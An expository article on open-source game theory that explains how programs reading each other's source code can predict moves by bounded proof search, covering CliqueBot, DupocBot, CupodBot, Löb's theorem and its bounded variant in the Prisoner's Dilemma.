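# Predicting another agent's actions from its source code by approximate theorem proving

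## What an agent can learn by reading another agent's program

An agent that can read another agent's source code has more direct evidence of what that agent will do than past behaviour provides, because the code and its input together determine the action unless the program makes random choices. Game theorists and logicians have studied this situation since the 1980s, mostly using short programs that each receive the other's code and then play one round of a game. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the field open-source game theory and includes human institutions in it, such as companies that read one another's bylaws.

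An agent can have another agent's source code without knowing what the code will do. The agent that makes the forecast (the predictor) has limited time, and the agent whose action it forecasts (the opponent) may run a long program, or one that is itself analysing the predictor. One way to cope is approximate theorem proving, in which the predictor treats "this program will cooperate" as a mathematical statement and tries to prove or disprove it, or at least estimate whether it is true, in the time available.

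The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the predictor's payoff comes first.

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Predictor plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Standard game theory therefore predicts that in a single round both will defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

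With shared source code, each player submits a program instead of choosing C or D directly. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs a move. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The rules must also cover programs that never finish. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) limits time or steps, Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, and Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lets a program that runs forever count as playing a default move, such as D.

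### Running, proving, estimating

The most obvious use of the opponent's code is to run it. The predictor feeds its own source to a copy of the opponent and waits for the answer, which is certain to be right if it arrives. Howard recognised that if the opponent also runs the predictor in order to decide, each simulation contains another and neither program ever answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a program that avoids this by cooperating without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying its move. When two of these programs meet, each level of the nested simulation has probability ε of being the last, so there are 1/ε levels on average, or twenty if ε is 5%. Simulation also takes roughly as much computation as the opponent itself uses, which is a serious problem if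 the opponent has the faster computer.

Alternatively, the predictor can look for a proof that the program returns C. A single proof can cover every possible input, and if some general fact determines how a loop ends, the predictor can use it instead of running a billion iterations.

Or the predictor can settle for estimating the probability that the program will cooperate, based on partial calculations, how similar programs behaved, or just what the code looks like.

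### What a proof about a program looks like

A proof system consists of a formal language, axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a simple program can check it. The standard choice here is Peano Arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers. Its statements can describe programs because numbers can encode a program's text and every stage of its execution.

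Take this three-line program:

```
def P(opp_source):
    if len(opp_source) < 0: return D
    return C
```

A proof that P returns C, whatever text *s* it receives, goes like this:

1. The length of *s* is zero or more. (Fact about lengths)
2. If the length of *s* is zero or more, the test in the second line of P fails. (Arithmetic)
3. The test fails. (From 1 and 2)
4. If the test fails, P goes on to its third line. (Meaning of "if" in the programming language)
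5. P goes on to its third line. (From 3 and 4)
6. If P goes on to its third line, P returns C. (Meaning of "return")
7. P returns C. (From 5 and 6)

Steps 3, 5 and 7 all use modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Written out fully in Peano Arithmetic, each step would take many lines about code numbers, but the argument would have the same structure. A test run of P would have shown its move against only one opponent, and a reader who only searched the program for the words "return D" would have worried for no reason.

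*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) measures proof length in characters rather than lines because a single line could be too long for any physical computer to store. The proof budget *k* is the maximum length, in characters, of the proofs that a bounded agent will search. In the version that Critch and his co-authors later used, the agent goes through all texts of up to *k* characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each one proves the statement it is trying to prove. They chose this method because it is clear, not because it is fast. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^20 texts of exactly ten characters. Real theorem provers use heuristics to decide where to look.

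The budget can change the result of a game against the same opponent. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, playing against a program that always defects. With a budget of ten characters, the search fails because even this very easy proof is longer than that, so the first program cooperates and, on the payoffs above, gets 0. With a budget of a billion characters (around 200,000 pages, by their estimate), it finds the proof, defects, and gets 1.

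A successful proof search is valuable because of soundness, which means that everything the proof system proves is true. If the system is sound, a program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates can never get the payoff of 0 for cooperating while its opponent defects.

A predictor learns much less from an unsuccessful search. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) distinguish "there is no proof of this within *k* characters" from "there is a proof within *k* characters that this is false". If the proof system is sound, the second implies the first, but the first does not in general imply the second. A predictor that has failed to prove cooperation may therefore be facing a defector, or a cooperator whose cooperation takes more than *k* characters to prove.

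Duclaux and colleagues also point out that a completed simulation is a kind of proof. If a program halts, one can write down each step of its run and justify it from the rules of the language. So every move that a halting program makes against a given opponent has a proof, though it may be enormous.

### What computability theory rules out

Two classical theorems limit what an agent can learn by reading another agent's program, but they don't make prediction hopeless, though they are sometimes cited as if they did. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a method for this existed, someone could write a program that applies the method to its own text and does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs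 forever". The method's answer about that program would therefore be wrong.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs *do* (as opposed to how their text looks) that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that, for any such property, no program can correctly sort all programs into those that have it and those that don't. "Returns C when it receives my source code" is such a property, and so is "cooperates with everybody".

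Both theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but a method could still work for the program at hand, or for most of the programs that people submit. The theorems also don't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "defect", which is easy to check.

If the rules require every program to halt, an agent can always find a program's move against a particular opponent by running it. But general questions about the program's behaviour can still be undecidable. Take any program M and build a player that runs M for as many steps as its opponent's source has characters, then plays D if M has finished and C if it hasn't. This player always halts, and it cooperates with every opponent exactly when M never halts. A method that could always tell whether a player cooperates with every opponent would therefore solve the halting problem.

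A predictor can work within the limits set by these theorems by answering "not settled" when it finds no proof. If it searches only for proofs of up to *k* characters, it always halts, because there are finitely many texts of that length. It never gives a wrong verdict if its proof system is sound, but on some programs it gives none. How often that happens depends on who wrote the programs. A programmer who wants others to cooperate has a reason to write code that is easy to prove things about, though a hostile one can write code as obscure as they like. Critch and colleagues count this incentive towards legibility among the attractions of proof-based agents. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) represent agents as formulas of arithmetic that need not correspond to halting programs. They remark that it is easy to write two such agents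 whose encounter none of the paper's proof systems can decide.

### Cooperation between exact copies

The earliest answer to the shared-code dilemma needs almost no analysis of behaviour. Following game theorist Ken Binmore's suggestion that players might see each other's code, Howard proposed a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Just before his paper was printed, he discovered that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Barasz and colleagues named the program CliqueBot.

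Such a program has to recognise its own text, and it can't do so by storing a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain a copy, and so on. Howard's way round this, which he wrote out in 37 lines of BASIC, is to have the program store its instructions a second time as data. It checks that the first part of the opponent's text matches the stored data, and then that the remainder consists of the same data again, marked as data. One stored text serves for checking both halves. (Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own source a quine.)

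Howard imagined a tournament between five programs that always defect and five copies of his own program, a CliqueBot, in which everyone plays everyone else once. On the payoffs used here, each defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot gets 3 from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 17.

Tennenholtz defined the general concept of a program equilibrium, which is a choice of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because each player gets 3, while a player who submitted any other text would face defection and get at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

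Tennenholtz also proved a much broader result. Programs that compare texts can sustain, in equilibrium, any combination of strategies (including randomised ones) that gives each player at least the payoff it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimise it. Some of these equilibria are unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can guarantee itself 1, there is an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4.

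The weakness of this approach is that it relies on comparing texts. Critch considers adding a comment to one copy of CliqueBot. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but each version compares its opponent's text with its own and finds a difference, so both defect and each player's payoff drops from 3 to 1. Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces would have the same effect, and that the result would be a population of nearly identical types of program, each cooperating only with its own type.

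Programs with identical text behave identically in this game, but so do many programs with different text. A test for "behaves the same as I do" would be better, but Rice's theorem implies that no method can test that for all programs. There are partial workarounds. Howard suggested that two programs might compare only the subroutines they use for this game, Mikio Nakayama defined a program that also recognises sufficiently similar programs as kin, and one can always attach a list of approved texts. Barasz and colleagues object that the list requires somebody to do all the relevant reasoning beforehand, outside the program. That seems to me a fair criticism of CliqueBot as a *predictor*, though players who can talk beforehand may not mind, because they can agree on a text.

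### Proved and probable predictions

A program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate can ignore comments and extra spaces in the opponent's source code, because a proof concerns what the code does. If the program finds such a proof, its prediction is correct as long as the proof system is sound and the opponent runs the same code that the program read.

A probabilistic prediction lacks the guarantee that a proof gives. Suppose the predictor gives a 90% chance that the opponent will cooperate, and therefore cooperates itself. If the estimate is well calibrated, the predictor averages 2.7 points, well above the 1 point from mutual defection, but it gets 0 in one game out of ten. If the opponent is deterministic, its code already settles what it will do, and the predictor is unsure only because it hasn't worked out the answer. Logicians call this logical uncertainty,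 as distinct from uncertainty about *which* program the opponent is running.

Duclaux and colleagues study the other uncertainty, about which program the opponent is. One of their programs receives a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. It adds up the probabilities of those it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold. Each proof is still sound, but the program is no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation, because the actual opponent may not be one of those it proved would cooperate.

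The opponent's programmer may also be trying to mislead an agent that reads the code. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview by Daniel Filan, Oesterheld recalls a programming tournament of about 2014 in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words as a sign of cooperation. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words but defected.

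## Two copies of a program that cooperates only on proof

DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", is about the simplest program that bases its move on a proof. It searches all texts of up to *k* characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

```
def DupocBot_k(opp_source):
    if proof_search(k, opp_source, "opp(DupocBot_k.source) == C"):
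        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Critch and colleagues gave the program this name in 2022. In 2016 Critch had called it FairBot, after an older version with no limit on proof length.

DupocBot's action is easy to work out when its opponent ignores its input. Against a program that always cooperates, DupocBot finds a short proof of this and cooperates, provided *k* is large enough to allow a proof of that length. Against a program that always defects, no proof of cooperation exists, so DupocBot defects. The outcome is much less obvious when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, because each copy returns C only after finding a proof that the other returns C.

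Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that both would defect. Their reason was mostly that, to prove that the other copy cooperates, it seemed a copy would have to prove that the other copy proves that it cooperates, and so on, and a text of *k* characters can't contain an endless chain.

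The guess is right if *k* is too small to hold the relevant proofs. But for every sufficiently large *k*, both copies find a proof and cooperate, so with the payoffs used here each gets 3 instead of 1. This follows from a theorem in logic that people tend to find just as surprising.

### Löb's theorem

"⊢ p" means that the proof system proves the statement p. "□p" is the statement "a proof of p exists", written in the language of arithmetic, which lets the system reason about it and sometimes prove it.

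Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to Peano Arithmetic and to systems that extend it:

> If ⊢ (□p → p), then ⊢ p.

In words, if the system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", then it can prove p. This is strange because "if p is provable, then p is true" looks harmless. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose it is false, though nobody knows that yet. One would still like to claim that if Peano Arithmetic proves the hypothesis, the hypothesis is true. But if Peano Arithmetic could prove that claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is false. So a sound system can prove "□p → p" only for statements that it can prove anyway.

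Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If p is "0 = 1", then "□p → p" amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", meaning the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1.

For DupocBot, let p be "the two copies cooperate with each other". Here "□p → p" follows from the code, whether or not the proof system is trustworthy, because if a proof of cooperation exists, the copies find it and cooperate. Critch and colleagues compare this with a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. A patient who can prove this about the cure, and who reasons as Löb's theorem describes, will come to believe in it, and it will work.

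### The version for proofs of limited length

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but DupocBot can only use proofs of at most *k* characters. Critch therefore proved a version that accounts for proof length, the parametric bounded Löb theorem. The notation □ₖp means "p has a proof of at most *k* characters".

The theorem depends on how many characters it takes to prove that a proof exists. Suppose p has a proof of *n* characters. The system can prove □ₙp by writing out an encoded version of that proof and checking it line by line. Let e(n) be an upper limit on the length of this second proof. Critch calls e the proof expansion function, and also requires that the system can prove that the limit holds in general.

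Now let p(k) be a statement about a number *k*, and let f(k) be a computable budget. The conditions are these:

- The system can express every computable function, can write the number *k* in roughly log *k* characters, and allows abbreviations within proofs.
- The budget f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of e(c·log *k*), whatever constant c one picks.
- The system proves, for all *k* at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

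The conclusion is that there is some threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every *k*.

The logarithm is there because any proof about DupocBot with budget *k* has to include *k*, and writing *k* down takes about log *k* characters. If e is linear, so that checking a proof takes at most some constant times its length, the budget only has to grow faster than log *k*. DupocBot's budget is *k* itself, which grows much faster. When *k* is a trillion, its base-2 logarithm is only about 40.

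### The proof, step by step

The argument below is Critch's, specialised to DupocBot and to a linear e. Let p(k) be "DupocBot with budget *k* cooperates with its copy". The proof uses two smaller budgets, s = √k and m = k^(3/4). (These are only convenient choices, and the general proof allows many others.)

1. ⊢ □ₖp(k) → p(k), for every *k*. If a proof of at most *k* characters shows that the copy cooperates, the search finds it and the program returns C. The system can establish this from the code without knowing whether such a proof exists.
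2. There is a sentence ψ(k) for which ⊢ ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)). In words, ψ(k) is "if this sentence has a proof of at most *s* characters, the copies cooperate". A result called the diagonal lemma supplies the sentence, by much the same trick that lets Howard's program check for its own text.
3. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most *s* characters. Adding roughly log *k* characters turns it into a proof of □ₛψ(k) → p(k), because of step 2.
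4. On the same supposition, the system can also prove □ₛψ(k), by checking the supposed proof. That takes at most e(s) characters, which is less than *m* once *k* is large.
5. Joining these two proofs by modus ponens gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about s + m + log *k*, which is less than *k* once *k* is large. So ⊢ □ₛψ(k) → □ₖp(k).
6. Combining this with step 1 gives ⊢ □ₛψ(k) → p(k).
7. But "□ₛψ(k) → p(k)" is equivalent to ψ(k), by step 2. So the system has proved ψ(k) for all large *k*. This proof treats *k* as a variable, so it has some fixed length N.
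8. Putting a particular number in place of the variable produces a proof of about 2N + log *k* characters, which is less than *s* once *k* is large. So ⊢ □ₛψ(k).
9. From steps 6 and 8, ⊢ p(k) for every *k* above some threshold.

If the system is sound, p(k) is then true and both copies cooperate. Each copy cooperates only if its search finds a proof, so a proof of at most *k* characters must exist.

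Only Step 1 uses any property of DupocBot. Because ψ(k) refers to itself, it expresses the endless chain ("the other copy proves that I prove that...") in one finite sentence, so the argument never has to work through the chain.

For example, with a budget of a trillion characters, *s* is a million and *m* is a billion. Step 4 then works as long as checking a proof takes less than a thousand times the length of the proof. Step 8 works for N up to a little under 500,000 characters.

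Could one prove by the same reasoning that the copies defect? That would require ⊢ □d → d, where d is "the copies defect". But a proof of d doesn't make either copy defect, because neither is looking for one. They defect only if no proof of cooperation turns up. To get from "d is provable" to "no proof of cooperation exists", one has to assume that the system never proves two contradictory statements, and with no limit on proof length a consistent system can't prove that about itself. Barasz and colleagues make the same point briefly: mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look coherent, and what breaks the tie is that the program acts on the presence of a proof. (A program with the opposite default, CupodBot, does end up defecting against its copy.)

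### Why nobody can exploit DupocBot

DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so if its proof system is sound, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This holds for any opponent and any *k*.

Self-cooperation, by contrast, holds only when the proof budget *k* is above a threshold. Duclaux and colleagues group their results by whether they need such a threshold. Some outcomes follow from soundness and hold at every budget, such as DupocBot's defection against a program that always defects. Outcomes that need a proof to exist hold only for sufficiently large *k*, including even DupocBot's cooperation with a program that always cooperates.

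Soundness doesn't stop DupocBot from exploiting others. If its budget is too small for the easiest proof, it defects against an unconditional cooperator and gets 5. It also exploits an opponent that would cooperate but whose code is too complex for it to analyse within its budget.

Two DupocBots with large budgets are in program equilibrium because neither player can gain by submitting a different program. If the remaining DupocBot still cooperates, the new program must have cooperated too, so it gets 3 as before. If DupocBot defects, the new program gets at most 1.

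No program can defect while DupocBot cooperates with it, so a copy of DupocBot cannot collect 5 points instead of 3 by switching to D at the end. Critch imagines the copies running on computers in separate rooms, set to print their answers at the same moment. Once the first copy has found its proof, nothing the second copy prints can affect it, so printing D seems better for the second copy. (Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, seems to recommend this.) But a program that printed D at that point would be a different program. The first copy would have read that program's code instead, and would not have found a proof that it cooperates.

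### From a forum post to programs that can run

The idea goes back to 2010, when Vladimir Slepnev posed two puzzles in the online post *AI cooperation in practice*. In the easier one, a program with access to its own source code checks all proofs up to some enormous length. If it finds a proof that it returns 1, it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. In the harder one, programs A and B also have access to each other's code, and each returns 1 if it finds a proof that A and B return the same value. They may use different proof systems and length limits. Slepnev believed that the program returns 1 in the easier puzzle and that A and B cooperate in the harder one. He called his proof tentative because he had been studying the subject for only four days.

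The discussion below the post included an example of a true statement about A that A can't prove. Suppose that A plays against a program that always returns 0. If A also returns 0, the two values are equal, which raises the question of why A doesn't find a proof of this and return 1, contradicting itself. Slepnev replied that A does return 0, but that the argument for this assumes A's proof checker is reliable. People outside the game can use this argument to know what A will do, but A can't turn it into one of its own proofs because, by Gödel's second theorem, it can't prove that assumption.

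Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, and built a general theory around it. Their FairBot cooperates exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves, at any length, that the opponent cooperates with it. Their version of the proof doesn't require the two players to be identical. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B "the second cooperates with the first". From the code, □A → B and □B → A. If there is a proof of "A and B", then there are proofs of A and of B, so B and A are both true. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves "□(A and B) → (A and B)", and by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

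FairBot is a modal agent, which means that its moves depend only on whether certain statements are provable. Those statements may concern only how the opponent plays against the agent itself or against other, simpler agents. FairBot's definition is: FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot). PrudentBot, a more selective agent, has a slightly longer definition. Because these definitions are formulas of provability logic, which studies the laws that □ obeys, an algorithm can work out what any two modal agents will play against each other. An existing program does this.

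These agents search through infinitely many proofs, so no physical computer could run them. Barasz and colleagues said that bounded variants of Löb's theorem are well known among logicians, and that with the right parameters all their theorems would hold for bounded versions of their agents. Eight years later, Critch and colleagues still found it unclear whether existing results in logic were adequate for bounded versions of all the modal agents. Critch's 2016 theorem does settle the question for FairBot.

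### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

The sentence ψ(k) works in the proof, but it has no obvious meaning for the agents in the game. Critch and colleagues found that unsatisfying and asked whether Löb's theorem could be proved without it, using a proof that refers to itself as a whole. Let c be a statement for which □c → c is already established. The proof would begin "this proof is a proof of c", infer □c, and then infer c. They posed this as an open problem, partly because two institutions might be able to use such an argument. Each would first adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and let the other inspect its rules and staff. Both would then sign a document predicting that they will cooperate, and reading it would lead them both to do so.

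Critch has since given a shorter argument for cooperation, which uses a lemma of James Payor's in place of Löb's theorem. It involves a small change to the program. Let E be "both programs cooperate". Each program now cooperates if it can prove "□E → E", meaning that a proof of mutual cooperation would be enough to bring it about. With no limit on proof length, the argument goes:

1. Anyone who has a proof of E can extend it to a proof of "□E → E", because a conditional with a true conclusion is true. So ⊢ □E → □(□E → E).
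2. From the code of the two programs, ⊢ □(□E → E) → E.
3. Chaining these together, ⊢ □E → E.
4. The system has now proved "□E → E", so it can also prove that a proof of it exists: ⊢ □(□E → E).
5. By step 2 again, ⊢ E.

Each line follows from the definition of the programs and elementary facts about proofs, and no sentence refers to itself. However, the new program's safety is no longer obvious. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, whereas this program needs only a proof of the conditional "□E → E". By Löb's theorem, if that conditional is provable, then E is provable too, so the opponent does cooperate if the system is sound. This argument for safety still relies on Löb's theorem, although the argument for cooperation does not.

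### How large must the budget be?

Nobody seems to know how large the threshold is. The bounded theorem guarantees only that a threshold exists, and Duclaux and colleagues don't compute theirs either. To get a figure, one would have to write out the fixed proof in step 7 for a particular proof system, count its characters, and determine e. Critch and colleagues listed the systematic tracking of proof lengths as an open problem in 2022.

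Critch argued that a linear e is reasonable for real theorem provers, because the work of encoding a proof and checking its lines is proportional to the proof's length. Critch and colleagues then assumed a linear e without proof. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a bound for one system, Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions C and D. Their computer-checked proof shows that e(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. A polynomial bound is enough because the argument applies e only to proofs whose length is a power of log *k*, so the result is still far below *k* when *k* is large.

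The argument requires e(log *k*) to be smaller than *k*, which may happen only when *k* is very large. If e(n) were n^16, ignoring constants, the condition would fail until *k* reached about 3 × 10^32. If e were linear, it would hold almost from the start. The polynomial bound therefore strengthens the case for self-cooperation, but by itself it doesn't guarantee cooperation at any budget for which a computer could store the proofs, let alone search them. Two actual DupocBots might still find a proof with a far smaller budget, since this limit applies only to what the argument guarantees.

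The only estimates of the proof's length are guesses. One comment on *AI cooperation in practice* suggested about 10,000, which would mean trying some 2^10,000 candidates. Another put the practical limit for brute-force search at a length of about 50 on a home computer, 100 for a worldwide computing effort, and 500 for a computer the size of the universe. If the first guess is even roughly right, two DupocBots that search all texts in alphabetical order will never finish.

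Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their own mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots using heuristic search in an existing proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs) could cooperate on an ordinary retail computer, but left this too as an open problem. They also point out that the more the two implementations may differ, the longer each takes to verify the other. A ready-made proof at the top of the list resembles CliqueBot's stored text in that a programmer has done the reasoning in advance, but it's less brittle because the program can keep searching if that proof doesn't fit.

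Heuristics don't help DupocBot against a program that always defects, because it has to search the entire space of proofs before giving up, as a commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out. Stopping the search at the first proof of defection would save time, but step 1 of the argument for self-cooperation, "If a proof of cooperation exists, the program cooperates", would no longer follow directly from the code, because the search might find a proof of defection first. To rule that out, the proof system would have to prove its own consistency, at least up to the length in question. DupocBot is therefore fastest against a cooperator whose program is easy to read, and slowest against a defector, even a simple one.

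### Different code, budgets and proof systems

Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot still cooperates with its copy if a comment is added to the copy's code, or even if the code is translated into another programming language. Critch proved this for a broad class of programs, which he calls G-fair. A program with budget *k* is G-fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent cooperates. Here ℓ is the length of the opponent's code, and the allowance G grows with ℓ because proofs about long programs tend to be long. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once both budgets are above some threshold, even if the budgets differ. When e is linear, an allowance of 7ℓ² is enough. For an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, that is seven million extra characters of proof.

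The result also holds with some randomness. Critch and colleagues describe a variant of DupocBot that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. For large *k*, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, that is 80% and 81%. One copy can cooperate while the other defects, so unlike DupocBot, the variant is not guaranteed to avoid the payoff of 0.

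Critch's theorem assumes that both programs use the same proof system. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots with different systems also cooperate, at least when proofs can have any length, if the systems have a suitable common core. The core must be a system in which Löb's theorem works. Both FairBots' systems must be able to prove all of the core's theorems, and the core must be able to prove that they can. The two systems may even contradict each other. For example, one FairBot could use Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is consistent", and the other Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". Both systems include the theorems of Peano Arithmetic, which is enough for the FairBots to cooperate.

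But the FairBot with the false axiom is no longer safe. Suppose an opponent cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that 0 = 1, and defects otherwise. No such proof exists, so this opponent always defects. However, the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent implies that the proof does exist, and therefore that the opponent cooperates. The FairBot thus proves that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0.

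## Two proof-searching programs with opposite defaults

DupocBot defects when its proof search fails. CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", is the same program with C and D exchanged. It searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none.

```
def CupodBot_k(opp_source):
    if proof_search(k, opp_source, "opp(CupodBot_k.source) == D"):
        return D
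    else:
        return C
```

CupodBot defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so if its proof system is sound, it never gets the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator. It can score 0, for instance against DefectBot (the program that always defects) when its budget is too small to prove that DefectBot will defect. Two copies of CupodBot with large budgets defect against each other, although according to Critch and colleagues, many readers think CupodBot is the nicer of the two programs and expect it to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DupocBot does.

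This follows from the argument for DupocBot's self-cooperation, with cooperation and defection swapped. Let d be "the two copies defect". If d has a proof of at most *k* characters, the copies find it and defect, so □ₖd → d follows from the code. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then supplies a proof of d for every sufficiently large *k*, so the copies defect and get 1 each. With a budget of ten characters, no such proof fits, so they cooperate and get 3 each.

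Critch and colleagues apply this to institutions that cooperate mainly because they understand each other too poorly to predict defection. They suggest that such an institution consider switching to policies more like DupocBot's before it reveals its inner workings.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

When DupocBot and CupodBot play each other, both with budget *k*, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. The table lists DupocBot's move first.

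| | CupodBot finds a proof | CupodBot finds none |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot finds a proof | C, D | C, C |
| DupocBot finds none | D, D | D, C |

Soundness rules out only (C, D), where DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates even though it defects. The other three outcomes are consistent with the code. If both cooperate, for example, DupocBot has proved that CupodBot's search fails, and that search does fail because DupocBot cooperates.

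Löb's theorem nearly, but not quite, shows that CupodBot and DupocBot cooperate with each other. A proof that CupodBot cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate. CupodBot would then find no proof that DupocBot defects, so it would cooperate too, making the original proof's conclusion true. But this reasoning assumes that the proof system never proves anything false, which the system can't prove about itself.

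Critch and colleagues conjectured that the outcome is (D, C) for large *k*, and listed the question as an open problem. They didn't accept the argument that the programs, as mirror images, should play opposite moves, which would leave only (D, C) because soundness excludes (C, D). Their objection was that both programs call the same proof checker, and swapping C and D in the programs doesn't swap them inside the checker. If the checker's language writes C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a proof about cooperation need not have a counterpart of equal length about defection. With a strict limit on proof length, a single extra character could change the result.

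### The transposition argument

Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem by constructing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of Peano Arithmetic, a symbol for each action, and an axiom stating that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. They call the exchange of the two action symbols transposition, and the argument runs as follows:

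1. Take any proof in this system and exchange the two action symbols throughout. The result is also a proof. The rules of logic work for any symbols, the axioms of arithmetic don't contain the action symbols, and the system includes the extra axiom in both orders. Since the length stays the same, a statement has a proof of at most *k* symbols exactly when its mirror image has one.
2. A statement about a program has to name the program, normally by a code number. Exchanging the action symbols would leave a plain number unchanged, so a statement about DupocBot would still be about DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name programs by expressions that contain the action symbols. Exchanging the symbols turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's, and the reverse.
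3. DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot plays C against DupocBot". The mirror image of this statement is "DupocBot plays D against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove. By step 1, either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. They can't both succeed, because the outcome would be (C, D), which soundness excludes. So both fail, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. This result holds for every *k*, whereas DupocBot cooperates with its copy only if the budget is sufficiently large. Two CupodBots are not in program equilibrium, since a player could replace one with DupocBot and get 5 instead of 1.

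The argument assumes that both programs use the same sound proof system with the same budget, and that the system has an exact symmetry between the actions. Critch and colleagues asked about any system that meets certain efficiency conditions, but Duclaux and colleagues claim an answer only for their own system. In a system where a proof's mirror image is a few symbols longer, one program might find a proof that just fits its budget while the mirror-image proof is too long for the other. I still expect (D, C) in most such systems, but the argument doesn't prove it.

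In this match, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but neither program finds a proof of the other's move, so neither failed search reveals what the opponent will do. If one reads each program's default move as a forecast that its opponent will make the same move, both forecasts are wrong, but DupocBot gets the higher payoff because it defects against a cooperator.

Even with a huge budget, DupocBot cannot use these four steps to prove that CupodBot cooperates, although they fit on half a page. Step 4 relies on the soundness of the proof system that DupocBot itself uses. If that system could complete the argument within *k* symbols, DupocBot would find the proof and cooperate, and the argument's conclusion would be false.

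### Why it is hard to prove that no short proof exists

If a search with a particular budget fails, the system can always prove that it failed by checking each of the finitely many texts of the permitted length and recording that none is the required proof. However, that record is far longer than the budget.

A program that Duclaux and colleagues call AntiBot shows that a true statement about a program's action doesn't always have a proof within the length limit. AntiBot searches for a proof, of at most *k* symbols, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. In a sound system the search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, but no proof of *k* symbols or fewer shows that it does. A proof that the search fails needs only a few more symbols to become a proof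 that AntiBot defects, so it must itself take at least roughly *k* symbols.

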